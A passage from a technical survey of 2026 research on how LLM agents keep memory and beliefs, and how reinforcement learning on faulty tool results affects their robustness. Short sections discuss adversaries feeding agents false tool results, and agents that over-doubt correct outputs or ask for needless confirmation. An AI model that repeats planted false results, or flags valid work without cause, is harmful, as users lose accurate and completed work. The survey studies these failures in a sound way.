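*PABU*, from February 2026, trains a model to keep a short text record instead of the transcript. The record contains the goal, the current stage of the task (such as "find the knife"), the actions already tried at this stage, the actions now available, and any observations the model chose to save. At each step, the model reads the record and the latest observation, then decides whether to save that observation, states the current stage and chooses an action.

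Across eight environments, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model that read the full transcript. But the new training also changed which actions the model learned to copy. A smaller experiment on ALFWorld, with Llama-3.2-1B, separates the two changes:

| What the model read | Actions it learned from | Success | Input tokens |
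|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | All actions in successful runs | 48.5% | 1.67 million |
| Transcript | Only actions that advanced the task | 80.5% | 1.39 million |
| Transcript | Unhelpful actions replaced with helpful ones | 84.5% | 1.02 million |
| Short record | Unhelpful actions replaced with helpful ones | 90.0% | 0.50 million |

Better training actions account for 36 of the 41.5 points gained, and the short record accounts for the other 5.5. If the test had 200 tasks, as the half-point scores suggest, 5.5 points is 11 tasks and could be due to chance. The reduction in input is much clearer, though the model also wrote 72% more text. The experiment provides little evidence about remembering hidden facts, since the researchers chose ALFWorld partly because agents do well there without saved observations.

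Belief Memory, by Liao and colleagues, keeps rival explanations. After an API times out, it can store both "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests", each with a score. The language model reads each new observation, extracts the conclusions it supports, and rates the strength of the evidence, Δ, from 0 to 1. A conclusion with score p then receives the new score:

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

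When the agent looks up a topic, it receives up to four conclusions with their scores. The scores don't have to add up to 1, and Liao and colleagues state that they are not calibrated probabilities. In the health-check example, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 that the service is down after one "down" result, but Belief Memory gives every new conclusion a score between 0.7 and 0.9. After ten "down" results and then one "up" from a service that doesn't change, the service is almost certainly down. Belief Memory would still cut the score for "down" to 0.25, as it does after any evidence for a rival conclusion. This suits a service that may have recovered, but it gives a single false reading far too much influence.

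On ALFWorld, Liao and colleagues filled the memory with expert demonstrations of other tasks. Qwen3-Next-80B succeeded in 59.9% of tasks with Belief Memory, 54.0% with the best of six other memory systems, and 22.4% when it saw only the current observation. None of these comparisons included an agent that reads its full transcript. The lead also depends on the collection size. The 59.9% comes from the best of six sizes, and Belief Memory scored below 54.0% with three of the others. On questions about long conversations, Belief Memory scored 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 41.0 for the best competing result.

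Success on ALFWorld fell to 28.7% when Liao and colleagues stored only the most likely conclusion, but only to 51.8% when they kept the alternatives and hid the scores. Most of the benefit came from listing the possibilities rather than scoring them, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

Xu and Fekri (2026), in *NeSyFS*, store facts as a network of short statements, such as "apple 1, at, side table 1". The language model turns each observation into statements and replaces any that have gone out of date. Before each action, the agent retrieves the statements relevant to its task. The table gives success rates with GPT-5:

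| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop (online shopping) | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 78.2% | 38.7% | 35.5% |
| Belief summarized in text | 77.6% | 39.8% | 36.0% |
| NeSyFS | 93.6% | 63.3% | 69.4% |

Replacing the transcript with a summary made almost no difference. NeSyFS did far better, but the network may not explain all of the improvement, because NeSyFS also has the model review each proposed action and plan ahead when it keeps rejecting them. A narrower test gives better evidence of the network's effect. When GPT-5 judged whether actions on ALFWorld served the task, it made 57 errors with the transcript, 52 with the summary and 42 with the network.

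The network usually holds one version of each fact, so it is closer to a single best guess than to a belief. The planner generates six possible futures, but they all start from the same network, so they can represent uncertainty about what will happen next but not about whether the apple is really on the side table.

### Confident errors from a wrong model

All these systems depend on assumptions about what each observation means. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) points out that nobody knows the true observation function in most real tasks. The list of possible states can also be incomplete, which *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) identifies as a source of error. In either case, a program can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still assign more and more probability to a false conclusion.

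Suppose the program in the health-check example assumes that each check is right 90% of the time and that errors are independent. The table shows the probability that the service is down after several "down" results in a row, under these assumptions and two alternatives. In the first alternative, each check is right only 60% of the time. In the second, the checks are as accurate as the program assumes, but there is a 5% chance that the monitor has broken and always reports "down".

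| "Down" results in a row | Program's belief | If checks are 60% accurate | If the monitor may be broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

These errors can change the decision. If a needless restart has a loss of 10 and leaving a broken service alone has a loss of 5, the agent should restart only when the probability that the service is down exceeds two thirds. After three results, only the program's belief justifies a restart. If the monitor may be broken, further "down" results eventually lower the probability that the service is down, just as complete agreement between sources can be a sign of copying.

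The Belief-State Engine logs any observation that is impossible under its model, which can help an operator diagnose a wrong model afterward. It would log nothing here, because a "down" result is always possible under that model. The transcript might contain a clue, such as a message that the monitor is restarting, but an agent that reads only the probabilities would not see it. Hiding the transcript therefore makes this kind of error harder to catch.

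The household belief that Kumar and colleagues used has a similar weakness. It assumes that a search always finds an object that is there, and it has no entry for "somewhere else". If an agent overlooked an egg behind the milk, the program would rule out the fridge, and each later failed search would move probability to the remaining places. Allowing a 10% chance of overlooking the egg would fix this. With five equally likely places, the probability of the fridge would fall from 0.2 to about 0.02 after one failed search. It would return to 0.2 once the agent had searched the other four places without success, which would give the agent a reason to look in the fridge again.

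Dixon's remedy is to give uncertain evidence less weight. He has a language model read the evidence and return a probability q(s) for each state, which the program combines with its predicted belief b̄:

b(s) ∝ q(s)^η · b̄(s)

With η = 1 the evidence has full weight, and with η = 0 it has none. If q is 0.9 for "down", one result raises the belief from 0.1 to 0.5 when η is 1, but only to 0.25 when η is 0.5. The lower weight delays overconfidence but doesn't prevent it, since ten such results still raise the belief above 0.999.

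The formula can also introduce an error. It treats q as a measure of the new evidence alone, but the language model's estimate may already account for how rarely the service fails. In that case, the model would correctly return 0.5 after one "down" result. The program would then apply the low starting probability a second time and leave the belief unchanged at 0.1.

Dixon notes that an agent with a wrong model can be dangerous precisely when it is confident. Yet his proposed risk score multiplies the size of possible losses by the uncertainty in the agent's belief, so an agent that is nearly certain of a false conclusion scores close to zero.

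Few experiments test what happens when an agent starts with a wrong belief or wrongly assumes how the state changes. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned a test with a wrong starting belief but didn't run it. They did remove the prediction step, which amounts to assuming that the state never changes. This had little effect, but the state never changed in their network game, and in the tiger game it changed only when the agent opened a door. Kumar and colleagues gave their agents the right starting probabilities even when objects were unevenly placed. Starting those agents with equal probabilities instead would have been a simple test of a wrong belief.

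In the closest test, Liao and colleagues found 102 cases in which a wrong conclusion ranked high in memory and the right one didn't appear among the results. For each case, they then supplied ten observations, drawn at random from a set in which half pointed to the right conclusion. Belief Memory moved the right conclusion above the wrong one after an average of 4.75 observations, and did so nearly twice as often as a memory that kept a single conclusion. Good evidence can therefore displace a wrong belief, but the test doesn't cover a system that misjudges the evidence, as the program does with the broken monitor.

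## Training agents on noisy environments

Most of the remedies so far add checks or records around the model but leave it unchanged. Training the model might let it handle faulty observations without reminders.

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. If every tool result in training is correct, an attempt that double-checks a result scores no higher than one that doesn't, and it scores lower if the reward penalizes length. The agent also gets no practice at recovering from errors. It may learn to rely on its tools completely, which works well in training but not when real tools return wrong results.

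Altering some tool results during training changes which attempts succeed. Attempts in which the agent retries a failed call or notices a missing field now do better than those in which it carries on regardless, so the algorithm reinforces those habits.

### What clean training does to robustness

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested three small models alongside versions trained by reinforcement learning on clean examples. All three trained versions did better on normal tasks, but slightly worse when their first tool call returned an error:

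| Model | Normal tasks, untrained → trained | After an error, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3% → 70.4% | 36.8% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% → 63.8% | 37.1% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% → 62.8% | 34.3% → 33.2% |

The drop for Llama could be due to chance. Supervised training, in which a model learns to copy correct examples, was much more harmful. A 3B model trained this way on clean examples succeeded on 59.8% of normal tasks but only 2% after an error.

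Other results are less worrying. *Bench2Robust* found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed a 4B model's scores by at most two points, with or without faults. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that clean training raised success on noisy tasks too, but noise still reduced the agents' success rate by about the same proportion. Clean training can therefore make an agent more capable without making it more robust, and it sometimes weakens the agent's ability to recover.

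### NoisyAgent

Chen and colleagues presented their own training method, NoisyAgent, in May 2026. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, adds two kinds of fault to the training tasks:

- User faults make a request vague, inconsistent or cluttered with irrelevant information.
- Tool faults replace a result with an error, cut it short, make it wrong or inconsistent, or add needless detail.

The user's underlying goal stays the same, so the same criteria can still score the attempt.

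The agent attempts each task dozens of times in parallel. At first, all the attempts are clean. The software then adds faults to some of them, but never more than half, and measures the gap between the success rates of the clean and noisy attempts. When the gap for one type of fault falls below 5 percentage points, the software makes that type more common and more severe.

Keeping some attempts free of faults matters because the algorithm learns from differences between attempts, and if faults make every attempt fail, it has no success to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that a 3B model tolerated occasional random tool failures during training, but learned more slowly and less steadily when 10% of calls failed.

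The algorithm compares each attempt's score r with the scores of similar attempts at the same task:

A = (r − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and A is the advantage. NoisyAgent calculates the advantage separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed and one of four noisy attempts does. If all eight formed one group, every success would have an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, the noisy success has an advantage of 1.73 and each clean success 0.58. The agent therefore gets more credit for succeeding despite faults and less for succeeding when the results it received were accurate.

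Each update then maximizes the average of this quantity over the agent's outputs:

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

ρ is the new probability of an output divided by its old probability, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.28. Outputs from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those from attempts with a negative advantage less likely, but changes beyond these limits bring no further benefit. This keeps a few unusual attempts from changing the model too much at once.

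Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and tested them on customer service, delivery, in-store and travel tasks. The noisy versions came from AgentNoiseBench. These are average success rates over six domains, with four attempts per task:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, clean → noisy | Share lost | Qwen3-32B, clean → noisy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% → 14.9% | 23% | 28.7% → 21.5% | 25% |
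| Clean only (GSPO) | 28.6% → 22.1% | 23% | 35.9% → 27.5% | 24% |
| NoisyAgent | 29.9% → 25.9% | 14% | 37.7% → 32.1% | 15% |

NoisyAgent builds on the GSPO algorithm. Two other algorithms used to train on clean tasks, GRPO and DAPO, scored slightly lower on average. NoisyAgent had the highest average success in every domain, with and without noise. But its lead over GSPO on clean tasks is only 1.3 to 1.8 points. All these comparisons also rest on two trained models, so another round of training could give a different result.

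Mixing clean and noisy attempts during training mattered much more than raising the difficulty gradually. In a test on delivery tasks with Qwen3-8B, the full method, which did both, had a success rate of 21.5% under noise. Adding faults to every attempt reduced the rate to 13.3%. Keeping the difficulty fixed reduced it only to 20.0%, a difference of about six successes in 400 attempts. The rate was 16.0% with clean training and 11.8% with no training.

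The noisy test, AgentNoiseBench, closely resembles the training. It uses similar types of fault, and several of the same researchers built it. The paper's main text describes synthetic training environments, but its appendix lists training tasks from the two benchmarks that also supplied the test domains. The comparison with agents trained on clean tasks is still fair because they had the same advantage, but it doesn't show how well the method prepares an agent for unfamiliar work. The scores also combine user faults and tool faults, so the part of the gain that comes from handling false tool results better could be small.

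One example suggests that the training mainly helps agents finish tasks. A customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. Both the untrained model and the NoisyAgent model find the right items despite errors from the tools. The untrained model then starts recommending desk lamps and never processes the return, while the trained model completes it. Chen and colleagues found that in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model completed, the untrained model had similarly gathered everything it needed but didn't take the final action. Training without noise might also have fixed some of these failures, since the untrained model had no extra training at all.

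### Training on random variations

Also in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues borrowed a method from robotics called domain randomization. Engineers train a robot in a simulator while randomly varying features such as surface textures, friction and sensor noise. If the variation is wide enough, the real world should look to the robot like one more version of the simulation.

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark applies the same idea to tools. It starts with 199 tasks, each requiring the right tool call in a single turn, and alters them in 22 ways. They name the groups of alterations after parts of a POMDP, but the names fit only loosely. The "observation" group covers only wording, and "reward" refers to information that should guide the choice of tool.

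They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 3,905 examples altered in the first three ways below. They left out the last group, tool errors, to test whether the training would carry over. The table compares this model with the untrained one and the one trained on clean examples:

| Group | What changes | Untrained | Clean training | Varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
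| Observation (4 types) | Typos or rewording in the request or tool descriptions | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Action (6 types) | An extra tool has the same name or a similar purpose | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Reward (6 types) | Names, prices or speeds make the wrong tool attractive | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Transition (6 types) | The first call returns an error, such as a timeout | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

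Varied training clearly helped with misleading tool information and with errors. It made no difference to confusion between similar tools, even though the training included that problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model is too small to learn the distinction. Model size may be part of the reason, but clean training had already raised the same score by eight points.

Part of the difficulty with misleading information comes from the test itself. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the model calls a tool named country_info.capital, which is correct in the normal version. The altered version keeps the same request but adds a tool named cou_info.cap and accepts only that one. On the two types that use such abbreviations, even the model with varied training scored only 12% and 14%. On the other four, the average was 27% with clean training and 44% with varied training.

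Training did not require clean examples. A model trained on half clean and half altered examples scored 46.1% across all the alterations, compared with 46.3% for a model trained only on altered ones. In NoisyAgent, by contrast, altering every attempt badly hurt performance. The results probably differ because the tasks here need only one correct call and the scoring gives partial credit, so a model can still learn from a failed attempt.

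### Faults that were not in the training

The improvement on tasks with tool errors is the main evidence that training carries over to new faults. Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between scores on normal tasks and tasks with errors was 27% smaller after varied training than after clean training. However, clean training had lowered the score on tasks with errors, and more than half of the 8.9-point gain from varied training only reverses that drop. The model with varied training scored 4.1 points higher on these tasks than the untrained model, and its gap between normal and error scores was almost the same (23.1 points, compared with 23.7).

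After an error, the model with varied training gave up without making another call in about 240 cases, compared with 380 for the clean-trained model. But the number of wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so some of the added persistence produced new mistakes.

The test also gives an agent full credit for repeating the right call after a message that its credentials are invalid or expired. With a real service, the repeated call would probably fail again, and the agent should report the problem. When Zhou and colleagues made a timeout recur up to three times, the clean-trained model's success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They didn't report this test for the model with varied training.

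A second experiment measured transfer more cleanly. Training only on altered wording and similar tools raised the score on misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0%. Adding examples of misleading information, with the same amount of training, raised it to 30.3%. Practice with other faults therefore accounted for a little over a third of the total gain.

None of these alterations gives the agent a false or outdated result from a working tool. *Bench2Robust*, from August 2026, includes both. It trained Qwen3-4B on multi-turn retail tasks with faults in up to 40% of tool calls. On 402 new tasks with faults, training raised the success rate from 20.1% to 26.4%. Adding notes to the untrained model's prompt worked better, raising it to 36.9%. The notes covered which tools could replace one another, when to retry, and which failures agents had usually recovered from. Combining the notes with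 training raised the rate to 40.8%.

The notes mostly helped with open failures. Training added more when the tool returned a wrong fact:

| Silent fault | Untrained | With notes | With notes and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete result | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Out-of-date value | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Wrong fact | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

A task could contain up to five random faults, so the last row may partly reflect better recovery from other faults. The benefit was smaller outside retail. Without notes, training raised success by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a separate tool-use benchmark, but made no clear difference on telecom tasks.

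These multi-turn tasks show that noise training can work beyond a single call, but they are short compared with a software project or a long investigation. The trained models are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and date from 2025 or earlier.

Deliberate deception is likely to be harder to handle than random faults. An agent trained on random faults can learn how often results are wrong and which habits usually fix them. In *Bench2Robust*, for example, random faults never hit the same tool more than twice in a row, so an agent can learn that a third call will work unless the tool is blocked for the whole task. Someone trying to deceive the agent can return the same false result every time, or choose one that fits what the agent already expects.

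None of the training studies tested an opponent who adapts to the agent. The closest evidence comes from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, which rewrote search results to include believable errors, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. Agents repeated these errors in 68% of cases on average. The study's training methods gave only limited gains, but prompting agents to verify results reduced the problem for search, code and summaries written by another agent. These errors were fixed in advance, so an opponent who learned from the agent's responses could deceive it more effectively.

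### Whether trained agents doubt too much

An agent trained in an environment with frequent faults might keep checking for them too often when faults are rare.

So far there is little sign that training on noise hurts performance on normal tasks. NoisyAgent scored slightly higher than clean training on these tasks, and the other two methods left scores about the same. *Bench2Robust* also varied the fault rate. With only 5% of calls at risk of a fault, its trained agent with notes still succeeded in 62.2% of tasks, compared with 53.2% for the untrained model.

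NoisyAgent didn't make more tool calls either. On normal retail tasks, the trained 8B model averaged 6.7 calls, compared with 7.1 for the untrained model and 7.4 after clean training. With noise, it averaged 11.4, compared with 13.9 and 13.7. It wrote about twice as much text in its replies, with and without noise, which makes it more expensive to run. Chen and colleagues interpret the longer replies as clearer communication, but they don't report how many of the extra words express doubt or ask for needless confirmation.

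An agent may question a correct tool result and still finish the task, so success rates and call counts can miss unnecessary doubt. *When Tools Lie* (2026) measures this doubt directly, as the share of normal trials in which an agent wrongly flags a valid tool output. The paper applies the measure to different ways of prompting an agent to verify its work. The same test would suit agents trained on noise, but it would need more than the paper's 31 normal trials per method, because even zero false alarms in 31 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 9%.

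*Don't Blindly Trust It* reports that prompting agents to repeat a search to verify its result helped Qwen2.5-7B but harmed Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen, verification tended to help on questions it could already answer from memory, and made no difference or did harm on the others. An agent trained to check more might show the same pattern, which an average score would hide.

Training can also encourage too many retries. *Bench2Robust* gave no reward to any attempt with four or more identical calls, and reduced the reward for successful attempts that ran past 12 steps. It also had to keep the model close to its starting point, because otherwise more than 80% of the model's behavior became repetitive within 30 rounds of training. The agent got no reward for stopping correctly when every route was blocked, so the study can't show that training taught it when to give up.
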